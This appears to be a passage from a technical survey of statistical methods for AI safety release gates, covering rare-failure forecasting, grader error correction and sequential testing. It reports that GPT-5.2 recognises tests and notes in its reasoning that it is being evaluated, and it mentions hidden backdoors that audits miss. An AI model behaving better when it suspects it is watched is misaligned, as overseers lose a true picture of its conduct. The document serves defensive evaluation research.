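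The researchers calculated the lowest rate at which their audit should detect failures that nobody has listed. They assumed that the audit would find any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations, and that there were at most ten new kinds. Under those assumptions, it should find every kind with a rate above about 0.003%. The rule of three would give a limit of 0.0004%, but only for a failure that the audit would recognise from a single case. The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds of misbehaviour. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

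### Models that recognise tests

A model that can recognise tests may behave better in them than it does with users. A candidate that recognises tests better than the baseline does could then pass the gate without being any safer.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own past work and asked it to classify each one as a test or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Some of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

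A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for mentions of being tested. In tests designed to reveal dishonest or scheming behaviour, GPT-5.2 wrote in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. A separate monitor judged that such thoughts affected the model's decisions more often in these tests than in the simulated deployment.

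On all three of the study's measures of test recognition, the rates in the simulated deployment were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. This is a strong argument for building at least part of a safety suite from real conversations. Developers still have to write their own examples of requests that are rare in real use, or collect them from past attacks.

### Extrapolating to rarer failures

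*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), presents a way to forecast failures too rare to appear in testing. It uses each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model shows the bad behaviour in response to that prompt. A prompt that gets a safe answer every time in testing can still have a small elicitation probability. The researchers found that the highest elicitation probabilities in a set of prompts rise predictably as the set grows.

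Suppose that 1 in 100 test prompts has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has one above one in 10,000. The natural logarithm of that threshold goes from −13.8 to −9.2, shrinking in size by a third. The method assumes that it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The worst prompt in 10,000 would then produce a failure about 0.2% of the time, the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%, and the worst in a million about 6.5%. In practice, Jones and colleagues transform the probabilities so that this pattern becomes a straight line, then fit the line to the ten highest values.

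They tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 prompts, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time. In most of the experiments, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful text, because this takes much less computation than sampling and grading many answers.

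Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, identify two assumptions behind these forecasts. The pattern has to stay a straight line beyond the range of the test, and the test has to include the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures in real use. The second assumption is easy to violate. If one conversation in a million is of a dangerous kind missing from a 1,000-prompt suite, the line describes only the other kinds. On WildChat prompts marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models to make their worst failures easier to forecast. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the forecast's mean squared error by a factor of about 60.

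*Importance sampling* estimates the rate of a rare failure by making the failure more common, then correcting for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) alters a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, samples answers from that version, and weights each harmful answer by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If 100 of 500 answers are harmful and each is 2,000 times less likely under the real model, the estimated rate is 0.2 / 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. Measuring that rate by direct sampling would take tens of thousands of samples. In the paper's tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling.

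Their results also show how much a single answer per prompt can miss. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests at temperature 0. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. The wording mattered even more. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, another model's probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million, so rerunning that prompt would almost never produce one. For the worst of 25 rewordings, the probability was 19%.

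The method requires access to the model's weights, so a company that uses another company's model can't apply it. It also requires a grader that recognises harmful answers, and the estimate applies only to the prompts tested.

Reichherzer and colleagues estimate rare failure rates by comparing a model before and after safety training. They reverse the changes that safety training made to next-token probabilities, and go further in that direction until failures are common. They measure the failure rate there and extend a line back to the real model. This worked for rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 with around 1,000 graded answers. It needs the token probabilities of both models and assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line along the way. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish 1 in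 100,000 from 1 in 1,000, but a gate couldn't rely on it to detect a doubling.

Developers can also concentrate testing on the prompts most likely to cause failures. Kim and colleagues found that on one maths problem, 82% of a model's failures came when a particular fraction in the question was 2/7. Their method learns which variants fail, tests those more often and corrects for the uneven sampling. It needed up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling. But it depends on failures being concentrated in a few recognisable variants, and on prompts that fit a fill-in-the-blank template, which real conversations don't.

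A developer who can only send prompts and read the answers has fewer options, but can still split a rare event into steps, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) does. If 1 in 10 prompts gives a fairly bad answer, 1 in 10 of those gives a worse one, and 1 in 10 of those gives a severe one, then the severe rate is 1 in 1,000, and the developer never has to measure anything rarer than 1 in 10. The paper uses this method to estimate how often models give extremely long or repetitive answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. The prompts came from a mathematical procedure rather than from users, so the probabilities can be used to compare models on the same artificial prompts but don't estimate how often users would see the behaviour.

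## Errors made by automated graders

The tests described so far assume that the grader marks every output correctly. When unsafe outputs are rare, even a small share of grading mistakes can account for most of the outputs marked unsafe.

### How false positives inflate the unsafe rate

A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of truly unsafe outputs that it marks unsafe. Its *specificity* is the share of truly safe outputs that it marks safe, and its *false positive rate* is the rest, the share of safe outputs that it wrongly marks unsafe. The observed unsafe rate mixes correct detections with false positives:

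observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a model's true unsafe rate is 2%, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. On 2,000 prompts, the model gives 40 unsafe outputs, and the grader catches 36 of them. It also flags about 39 of the 1,960 safe outputs. The observed rate is about 3.8%, nearly twice the true rate, and more than half of the flagged outputs are safe. This grader still grades 97.8% of all outputs correctly, so high overall accuracy is a poor guide to how far to trust a low unsafe rate.

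Rearranging the formula gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

In the example, this is (0.0376 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.02, which is the true failure rate of 2%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the correction in this form for failure rates, assuming the grader does better than guessing.

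The corrected figure depends heavily on the false positive rate. In the running example, the baseline's observed rate was 2.0%. If the grader's sensitivity is 90% and its false positive rate is 1%, the true rate is about 1.1%. If the false positive rate is 2% instead, the true rate is zero and all 40 marks were mistakes.

### Mistakes that affect both versions equally

If the grader has the same error rates on both versions, the false positives cancel when the developer subtracts one score from the other:

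observed rise = true rise × (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Statisticians call the quantity in brackets Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. The grader above has a *J* of 0.88, so a true rise of 1 point would appear as 0.88 points.

The shrinkage doesn't reverse the direction of the comparison, and a developer who knows *J* can correct for it by dividing the bounds by *J*. With the doubled data, the candidate's upper bound was 0.95 points, inside the 1-point margin. If *J* is 0.9, the corrected bound is about 1.05 points, and the candidate no longer passes.

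False positives also add noise. If they fall on different prompts for the two versions, a 2% false positive rate alone makes the versions get different grades on nearly 4% of prompts. Detecting a 1-point rise with 80% power would then take about 3,600 prompts instead of 1,110, even if the grader caught every unsafe output.

### Mistakes that depend on a version's style

A new version often writes differently from the old one. It might explain its refusals at length, or surround a harmful answer with warnings. If this affects the grader, its error rates differ between the versions and no longer cancel. Here are two invented candidates:

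| | True rate | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2% | 90% | 1% | 2.8% |
| Candidate with long refusals | 2% | 90% | 2% | 3.8% |
| Candidate that adds warnings | 4% | 45% | 1% | 2.8% |

The candidate with long refusals is as safe as the baseline but looks 1 percentage point worse to the grader. If the grader's verdict differs between the two models on 4% of prompts, a difference test would block this candidate about 70% of the time with 2,000 prompts and almost always with 20,000. The candidate that adds warnings is twice as unsafe as the baseline but looks the same to the grader, so a non-inferiority test becomes more likely to pass it as the suite grows. More prompts don't fix either error, because they give a more precise estimate of the graded failure rate rather than the true one.

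A grader can be equally accurate on two model versions and still make one look less safe than the other. In an example from *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), two systems are both unsafe half the time, and the grader is right on 80% of each system's outputs. Yet its average estimate of the unsafe rate is 46% for one system and 60% for the other. Those figures fit a grader with a sensitivity of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. *J*, the sensitivity minus the false positive rate, is 0.6 for both, so comparing *J* would not reveal the problem any more than comparing accuracy would.

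The paper also collects real cases. Both a rule-based grader and one using GPT-4 often marked a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. Another study found that models appeared to comply with fewer harmful requests when their answers were longer, possibly because grader errors vary with length.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured the effect of grader errors using questions with known answers. On biology questions, the open model Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than another open model, Qwen 2.5 7B. When a third model, Mistral Large, graded the answers, Gemma appeared 12.7 points less accurate than Qwen. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with the same error rates for both models increased the error, making Gemma appear 33 points less accurate, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points.

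The grader was much worse on Gemma's answers (*J* = 0.09) than on Qwen's (*J* = 0.38), and dividing by a small *J* magnifies any mismatch. Most safety graders are probably better than that. But even on maths questions, where *J* was higher and did not differ clearly between the models, the raw marks showed a 4.6-point gap when the true gap was 0.3.

### Does the grader matter more than the test?

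In *SURE*, a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) paper, Han, Jung and Lee compared the two choices directly. Their protocol uses a frozen test suite, a grader policy that the developer declares, and an exact paired test. The gate returns "release", "block" or "escalate", along with an audit card that records the paired counts, the assumptions about the grader, how much the verdict depends on the choice of gate, and how the marks compare with human marks.

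An exact paired gate, applied to 10 pairs of models under 12 policies that each used a single grader, rejected the update in 56 of the 120 combinations. Depending on the model pair, it rejected the update under anywhere from 0 to 11 of the 12 graders. Other paired gates gave the same verdict as the exact one in 95 of 96 comparisons.

The total of 56 blocks is better evidence that graders disagree than the range from 0 to 11 per pair. Zero is a unanimous verdict and 11 is nearly unanimous, and some updates may have been worse than others. If every rejection counts as a block, and no pair had more than 11, the 56 blocks were spread over at least six pairs, and the graders were split on each of those. From these counts, replacing one grader with another at random would change the verdict between 10% and 45% of the time, while replacing the test changed it about 1% of the time.

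A developer who has already chosen a paired test therefore gains more from checking the grader than from refining the statistics. This applies to choosing among tests of the same hypothesis, not to choosing between a difference test and a non-inferiority test.

Disagreement between graders doesn't show which of them is right, so Han and colleagues also had five people mark 300 cases in a blinded audit. The annotators agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.823 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). They found grader policies that were stable but uninformative, as a grader that marked everything safe would be. An audit of 300 cases can expose a useless grader, but it can't measure a 2% false positive rate precisely, because it would contain about six false positives at most.

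### Combining human labels with machine marks

To correct the marks, the developer needs people to label some of the outputs. The correction then has two sources of uncertainty, the limited number of prompts and the limited number of human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the Rogan–Gladen estimate. Applied to an unsafe rate, it is

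variance = [*p*(1 − *p*) / *n* + (1 − *r*)² × *F*(1 − *F*) / *m*₀ + *r*² × *S*(1 − *S*) / *m*₁] / (*S* − *F*)²

*p* is the observed rate of unsafe outputs among *n* machine-marked outputs, and *r* is that rate corrected for the grader's errors. *S* is the grader's sensitivity and *F* is its false positive rate. People labelled *m*₀ safe outputs and *m*₁ unsafe ones. When unsafe outputs are rare, *r*² is tiny, so the uncertainty from the labels comes mostly from estimating *F*. Most of the labels should therefore go to safe outputs.

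*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) skips the error rates. It takes the unsafe rate from the machine marks and subtracts the grader's average error on the labelled outputs:

estimate = machine rate on all other outputs − (machine rate − human rate) on the labelled outputs

PPI++, a refined version of PPI, starts from the human rate and weights the machine marks by how informative they are. If the grader is useless, the weight falls to about zero and only the human labels count. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, and that PPI++ with the best weight matches the most efficient estimator they derived for yes-or-no marks.

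The table applies their formulas to a model with a true unsafe rate of 2% and a grader with 90% sensitivity. People label 1,000 randomly chosen outputs, and the grader labels those and 2,000 others. The figures are standard errors in percentage points.

| Method | False positive rate 2% | False positive rate 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| PPI | 0.63 | 0.37 |
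| PPI++ | 0.38 | 0.30 |

With the worse grader, two of the three corrections are less precise than using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues derived the condition for when this happens. With unlimited machine marks, the Rogan–Gladen correction in this example is more precise than the same number of human labels alone only when the false positive rate is below about 1.4%. They also tested seven graders on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two answers, and none was good enough to improve on human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

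The better method also depends on how the developer chose the labelled outputs. Unsafe outputs are rare, so a developer may add extra ones to the labelled set. Lee and colleagues show that PPI is biased when the true unsafe rate differs between the labelled set and the test. With the worse grader above, a half-unsafe labelled set would make PPI estimate an unsafe rate of 7.8% instead of 2%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still be right, because it uses only the grader's error rates on safe and unsafe outputs. PPI++ is therefore the better choice when the labelled set is a random sample from the test, and Rogan–Gladen is better when the set contains extra unsafe outputs.

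A fixed ceiling on the unsafe rate needs a similar adjustment. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the ceiling to the grader's scale, then lowers it to allow for uncertainty. With the worse grader, a ceiling of 3% becomes an observed rate of 4.64%. If the developer knew the grader's error rates exactly, a model tested on 2,000 prompts would need an observed rate below 3.87% to pass. If the developer estimated them from 1,000 safe and 100 unsafe outputs, the limit would be 3.58%. A model with a true rate of 2% would have an average observed rate of 3.76%, so having to estimate the error rates would lower its chance of passing from about 60% to about 40%.

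### Labelling both versions

Labels on the baseline's outputs can't correct grader errors that depend on the candidate's style. Fiedler recommends labelling outputs from each version and reporting *J* for both and the difference between them. In his biology comparison, PPI++ with separate labels correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. When the diagnostics look bad, he advises weakening the claim rather than choosing the estimator with the most favourable result.

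Using separate labels for each version makes the estimated difference less precise. With 1,000 labels per version and the worse grader, the PPI++ estimate of the difference would have a standard error of about 0.53 points if the two versions' estimates were independent, compared with 0.30 for the raw marks in the running example. With a standard error of 0.53, an unchanged candidate would pass a 1-point non-inferiority test about 60% of the time. Using the same prompts for both versions should reduce the standard error, but probably not to 0.30.

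A quicker first step is to read every output that the grader marked unsafe, which is 92 outputs in the running example. This removes all the false positives, but it can't find unsafe outputs among the 1,948 candidate outputs that the grader marked safe. If people read 500 of those and found none unsafe, the rule of three would still give an upper bound of about 12 missed outputs in the whole set, which equals the entire observed rise. Checking only flagged outputs therefore protects a gate better against false alarms than against missed regressions.

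Planting known failures is another way to measure a grader's sensitivity when real failures are rare. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) took records of AI agents working correctly in a simulated hospital records system and made 416 copies with one error each, such as a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory check. Six language models graded the originals and the copies separately.

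When the graders saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 54% to 56% of the correct runs and flagged the faulty ones no more often. When they also saw the agent's actions and the system's responses, they flagged 6% to 8% of the correct runs, and the rate for faulty runs was 59 to 83 percentage points higher. The benchmark's own grader passed all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check.

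A developer could plant the same failures in outputs from both versions and compare how many the grader catches in each. Planted failures may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, so this check doesn't replace labels on real outputs.

### When the grader changes

Developers also replace graders, and the baseline's old score can't be compared with scores from a new grader. If the old grader had a false positive rate of 1% and the new one has 1.5%, the measured unsafe rate rises by about 0.5 percentage points even if the model hasn't changed. That is almost as large as the 0.6-point rise observed in the running example.

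When the grader changes, the developer can mark the baseline's saved outputs again with the new one. This takes only the grader's running time, and the comparison is then as precise as any other paired comparison, apart from the randomness in the grader's own marks. Marking the outputs again removes the jump in scores caused by changing graders, but not any bias towards one version's style. The new grader may also have a different bias from the old one, so the developer has to estimate the error rates again. Fiedler notes that this takes no new human labels if the new grader marks the outputs that people have already labelled. For PPI, those outputs must still come from the version under test.

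Some graders give a score, which the developer turns into a decision with a cut-off. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) covers a safety grader that helps to train models and can pass responses to a second grader when its confidence is below a cut-off. After a version update, the protocol reruns the grader on all the labelled items and keeps the old cut-off if it still meets the original rule. For one update, choosing a new cut-off would have moved it to 0.86 because of one or two items, loosening the gate without any real change in the grader.

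A developer that rents a grader from another provider may not know when it changes, so *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) treats the grader's earlier validation as void when the model version changes. To detect a silent change, the developer can regrade the same saved outputs before every release and compare the new grades with the old ones. If 10 grades change from safe to unsafe and 9 change back, the difference is probably noise. If 20 change to unsafe and 2 change back, the one-sided p-value from McNemar's test is below 0.001, and the developer should regrade the baseline before comparing anything with it.

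## Looking at results before the test is finished

The tests described so far assume that the developer decides how many prompts to run, runs them all, and looks at the result once. In practice people often look earlier, usually because of money or time. Bhardwaj's figures suggest that one regression check of an AI agent can cost tens of thousands of dollars. A release date may also arrive before the last run finishes. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests whether models understand stock-price charts, notes that teams paying for each query routinely stop early because the budget runs out, the provider withdraws the model, or they have seen interim results.

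Stopping early can also be sensible. If a candidate gives unsafe outputs on 30 of the first 100 prompts, there is little point in running the other 1,900. But an ordinary test's error rates hold only when the number of prompts doesn't depend on the results.

### Why extra looks cause false alarms

Suppose a developer plans to run 2,000 prompts but checks for a significant rise after every 400 and blocks the candidate at the first one. If the candidate is no different from the last model, it has a 5% chance of being blocked at the first look. If it passes, random variation can still push the p-value below 0.05 at any of the four later looks, and the block stands even if the remaining prompts would have brought the p-value back up.

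*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, a 1978 paper, gives the overall false positive rate for repeated two-sided tests at the 5% level, with the looks equally spaced:

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

Five separate tests on new data, each at the 5% level, would give a 23% chance of at least one false positive. Five looks at the same test as it runs give a smaller chance, because each look reuses the earlier results. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated 20,000 trials of a reading app that had no effect, with 100 looks in each, and got a false positive in 37.6% of the trials.

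Repeated looks at the results add false alarms to a difference test. In a non-inferiority test, they add missed regressions if the developer stops at the first pass, because a candidate exactly at the margin has several chances to look better than it is. A developer can also misuse a difference test by releasing the candidate at the first look that shows no significant rise. That will nearly always be the first look, so the test effectively ends after 400 prompts.

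The developer can watch the results arrive without harm, as long as nobody acts on them early and the gate uses only the complete set of 2,000. To act on an early result, the developer needs a test designed for it.

### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

The statistician Abraham Wald published the *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT) in 1945. According to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, manufacturers used it for quality control during the Second World War.

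The test compares two specific hypotheses. Suppose the developer knows from long experience that the baseline's unsafe rate is 2%, and wants to know whether the candidate's is also 2% or has doubled to 4%. After each output, the developer works out how many times more likely the results so far would be at 4% than at 2%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

- An unsafe output adds ln(0.04 / 0.02) = 0.693.
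- A safe output adds ln(0.96 / 0.98) = −0.0206.

One unsafe output therefore counts for as much as about 34 safe ones. The total starts at zero, and the test ends when it reaches one of two boundaries. If *α* is the accepted false alarm rate and *β* the accepted rate of missed regressions, the boundaries are

block at ln((1 − *β*) / *α*), release at ln(*β* / (1 − *α*))

With both rates at 5%, these are ln 19 = 2.94 and −2.94. Five unsafe outputs in the first 30 prompts bring the total to 2.95, which is enough to block. The quickest possible release takes 143 safe outputs in a row. Between those extremes, the limits move up as the test goes on:

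| Prompts run | Release if unsafe outputs are at most | Block if unsafe outputs are at least |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 9 |
| 300 | 4 | 13 |
| 500 | 10 | 19 |
| 800 | 18 | 28 |

By Wald's formulas, the test takes about 420 prompts on average if the true rate is 2% and about 330 if it is 4%. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 800. No other test with these error rates takes fewer prompts on average when the true rate is 2% or 4%.

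The test saves fewer prompts when the true rate lies between the two hypotheses. At a true rate of 2.9%, the total drifts neither up nor down, so the test takes about 610 prompts on average, and about one test in four runs past 800. The total will eventually cross a boundary, but the developer can't know when. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests this problem as a possible reason why the method never became common in clinical trials, though it overstates the problem by describing the test as bound to continue forever in such cases. The simplest solution is to set a maximum number of prompts in advance and treat a test that reaches it as inconclusive.

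The SPRT also assumes that the prompts are independent and arrive in random order. The developer should shuffle the prompts, because if the suite lists all its copyright requests first, the candidate could be blocked before it reaches any other topic. The weakest assumption is that the baseline's rate is exactly 2%. In the running example, that figure is an estimate with a standard error of 0.31 points, and the test does not account for this uncertainty. Comparing the versions prompt by prompt avoids the problem.

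### Group-sequential designs

Clinical trials more often use a *group-sequential design*, which allows a few planned looks and sets a stricter threshold at each one than a single test would use. An unchanged candidate has some chance of being first blocked at each look, and the thresholds are set so that these chances add up to 5%.

*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* describes the two classic ways to do this. Pocock's method uses the same threshold at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's is very strict at first and relaxes towards the end. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with five looks, the p-value has to be below these figures:

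| Prompts run | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.017 | 0.00005 |
| 800 | 0.017 | 0.003 |
| 1,200 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| 1,600 | 0.017 | 0.025 |
| 2,000 | 0.017 | 0.040 |

After 400 prompts, Pocock's threshold would block a candidate with six newly unsafe prompts and none newly safe, while O'Brien and Fleming's would require 15 newly unsafe prompts. Pocock's method catches bad candidates sooner, but its threshold is stricter than O'Brien and Fleming's at the end. If the running example had reached the fifth look, its p-value of 0.033 would have blocked the candidate under O'Brien and Fleming's method but not under Pocock's.

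The O'Brien–Fleming design limits false positives while adding very little to the maximum sample size. In simulations of website experiments, *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found that peeking without adjusting the significance threshold raised the false positive rate above 8% with two looks and above 11% with four, while O'Brien–Fleming thresholds kept it near 5%. With one interim look, the maximum sample size rose from 500 per group to between 502 and 519, depending on the stopping rule.

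The developer has to keep to the plan. A later refinement, the *spending function*, fixes how much of the 5% may be used once a given share of the data is in, so a look can move if a batch of runs finishes late, but not because the results look interesting. A developer who acts on an unplanned sixth look loses the guarantee. The thresholds also rely on the bell curve, which is a poor approximation when 400 prompts have produced only about seven flips, so the exact test is safer there.

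### Tests by betting

A newer family of tests lets the developer look at the results at any time, without planning the looks in advance. Patra and Jha explain such a test as a bet against the null hypothesis. A bettor starts with one unit of money and plays a game that is fair if the null hypothesis is true, so a large gain is evidence that it is false.

McNemar's null hypothesis, for example, is that each flip is equally likely to go either way. Suppose the bettor bets a third of their current wealth that each flip will be newly unsafe. A newly unsafe prompt multiplies the wealth by 4/3, and a newly safe one by 2/3. If the null hypothesis is true, the average multiplier is 1, so the bettor should expect no gain.

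*Ville's inequality*, published in 1939, is the result that if the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the bettor's wealth *ever* reaches 1/*α* is at most *α*. If the wealth reached 20 more than one time in 20, a bettor who stopped on reaching 20 would leave with more than the starting unit on average, which is impossible in a fair game. So the developer can check the wealth after every prompt and reject the null hypothesis when it reaches 20, with a false positive rate of at most 5%. A wealth process with this guarantee is called an *e-process*.

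In the running example, the final wealth is

(4/3)²⁴ × (2/3)¹² = 7.7

This is well short of 20. The one-sided p-value from the same flips was 0.033, so a developer who had fixed the 2,000 prompts in advance would have rejected the null hypothesis, but one who could stop at any time would not have. With the doubled data, the bettor would have reached 20 along the way and finished with a wealth of 59.

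That bet can only justify blocking. To release the candidate, the developer bets against the hypothesis that the rise is at least the margin of 1 point. Each prompt multiplies the wealth by

1 + *λ* × (0.01 − *d*)

Here *d* is 1 for a newly unsafe prompt, −1 for a newly safe one and 0 if the marks agree, and *λ* sets the size of the bet. With *λ* = 0.5, each prompt without a flip raises the wealth by 0.5%, a newly unsafe prompt nearly halves it, and a newly safe one raises it by half. An unchanged candidate with a flip rate of 1.8% would typically reach a wealth of 20 after about 1,230 prompts. The running example ends with a wealth of 0.18, so it gives no support for release.

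A *confidence sequence* is the matching interval. The developer plays a separate game against every possible value of the rise and keeps the values against which the bettor has not reached 20. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, define it as a sequence with at most a 5% chance of ever excluding the true value, at any point in the test. An ordinary interval has that guarantee only at one sample size chosen in advance, but it is narrower. With a common construction tuned to be narrowest at 2,000 prompts, the confidence sequence's bounds for the running example would be about −0.2 and 1.4 points, compared with 0.1 and 1.1 for the ordinary interval.

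The developer may change the size of the bet at any time, but must set it before seeing the next result. Groups of related prompts are also a problem here, because if ten rewordings of one incident all flip together, the developer wins ten bets on what is really one event. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* treats each group of related items as a single bet when it needs a valid test, and uses the item-by-item version only to describe the results.

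Bayesian methods offer another way to stop at any time. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes ending an evaluation once the estimate is precise enough for its purpose, because a Bayesian result depends on the data and the prior but not on the reason for stopping. Patra and Jha accept this but point out that it doesn't limit false alarms. If a developer stops as soon as the evidence looks strong, the risk of error depends on the prior, and some widely used default priors don't keep errors rare. Stopping because an interval is narrow is less risky than stopping because the interval is on the right side of the margin. Both approaches assume that the model stays the same throughout the test, which *Knowing When to Stop* lists as one of its conditions.

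### When a fixed-size test is better

Tests that allow stopping at any time have less power than tests with a fixed sample size. Patra and Jha also simulated a reading app with a small real effect. With 200 pupils per group, a test planned for that number detected the effect 52% of the time, and the e-processes detected it 17% to 21% of the time, depending on how the bets were tuned. When the trial could continue to 1,000 pupils per group, the e-processes detected the effect in 89% to 95% of trials. With the middle tuning, half of the trials that detected it had done so by 390 pupils.

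In the doubled data, a release gate that uses the betting test also needs more prompts than one with a fixed sample size. With 4,000 prompts fixed in advance, the candidate passed the non-inferiority test. In the betting version, the wealth would have reached only about 5 even with the best constant *λ* chosen in hindsight, and the developer would have had to keep testing.

A developer who can run only a certain number of prompts, and will run all of them anyway, should use a fixed-size test. This is usual for a suite of single questions, which a server can answer in parallel within minutes. The full run also gives results for each topic, whereas an early stop would leave some topics almost untested. Sequential tests are worth using when each run is expensive and runs arrive over hours or days, as with agents. If the developer can name a few sensible times to check the results, a group-sequential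 design is usually better than an e-process because it loses much less power.

### An audit that stops as soon as it finds a change

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024; published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025) describes a betting test for comparing two versions of a model. Both versions answer the same prompts, and a scoring program gives each answer a number from 0 to 1. A small neural network learns from earlier results to tell the two sets of scores apart, and the test bets that the difference will continue in the next batch. The test flags a change when its betting wealth reaches 20 times its starting amount.

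The test has a *tolerance*, *ε* (epsilon), which is how much change the auditor will accept. After every prompt the test divides the bettor's wealth by e^*ε*, so the bettor builds up wealth only if the difference is larger than the tolerance. Richter and colleagues measured a difference of 0.0038 between Llama 3 8B and the same model with other sampling settings. If *ε* is set to that value, the bettor loses about a third of the wealth every 100 prompts unless the bets win it back.

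The main experiments used small open models from 2023 and 2024: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. Richter and colleagues trained each one further to remove its safety training, saved ten corrupted versions along the way, and tested them for toxic answers with the tolerance set to zero. Within 2,000 prompts, the test flagged almost 80% of runs even for the corrupted versions closest to the original. It needed fewer prompts, often a few hundred, to flag versions further from the original.

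The experiment measured false positives by comparing each original model with itself, using different random seeds. The rate stayed below 5% for all three models. But each comparison was repeated only 24 times, so a rate below 5% means at most one false positive per model, and one in 24 is compatible with a true rate well above 5%. Ville's inequality is better evidence for the guarantee than this experiment is.

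They then trained Llama 3 on five sets of harmless tasks and varied the tolerance. At the lowest tolerance, the test flagged all five versions every time. The most toxic version was trained on a mix that included describing code and detecting stereotypes, and it was more toxic than a publicly available Llama 3 that someone had trained to refuse less. As expected, detection fell as the tolerance rose towards the real difference. For one version, the test gave false positives in 3 of 24 runs at two settings. This may have been chance, since a test with a true false positive rate of 5% would give three or more in 24 runs about 12% of the time.

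This test alone isn't enough for a release gate. It detects change in either direction. In another experiment, for example, it flagged Aya 23 as different from Llama 3 at translation after only 100 prompts, and Aya was the better translator. The tolerance is also a distance between distributions, measured by a neural network, which is harder to justify to a regulator than a margin in percentage points. Richter and colleagues add that the test can't find an isolated change such as a backdoor, a hidden trigger that ordinary prompts never set off. Removing a small model's safety training is also a much larger change than the 1-point rise in the running example.

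### Newer work on stopping early

More recent papers try to reach a decision with fewer prompts by choosing them carefully. Hsu and Shekhar use the records of earlier models to predict which questions a new model will get right, ask the most informative questions first, and update a confidence sequence after each answer. They found that no rule for choosing questions was best in every setting, and that choosing uniformly at random often did about as well as the more sophisticated rules and sometimes did better.

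Their paper is a preliminary version, and all its tests use synthetic data. On sets of 500 questions, the evaluator stopped when the confidence sequence was between 5 and 15 points wide, and some runs used every question without reaching that width. That precision may be enough for ranking models by ability, but a safety gate with a 1-point margin needs far more.

*CELEUS* (2026) combines the same two ideas, informative samples and e-processes, using cheap predictions of each result to decide which outputs to grade. This suits a developer whose main cost is human labelling. The saving depends on how accurate the predictions are, and predictions learned from the baseline are likely to be least accurate on prompts where the candidate behaves differently from it.

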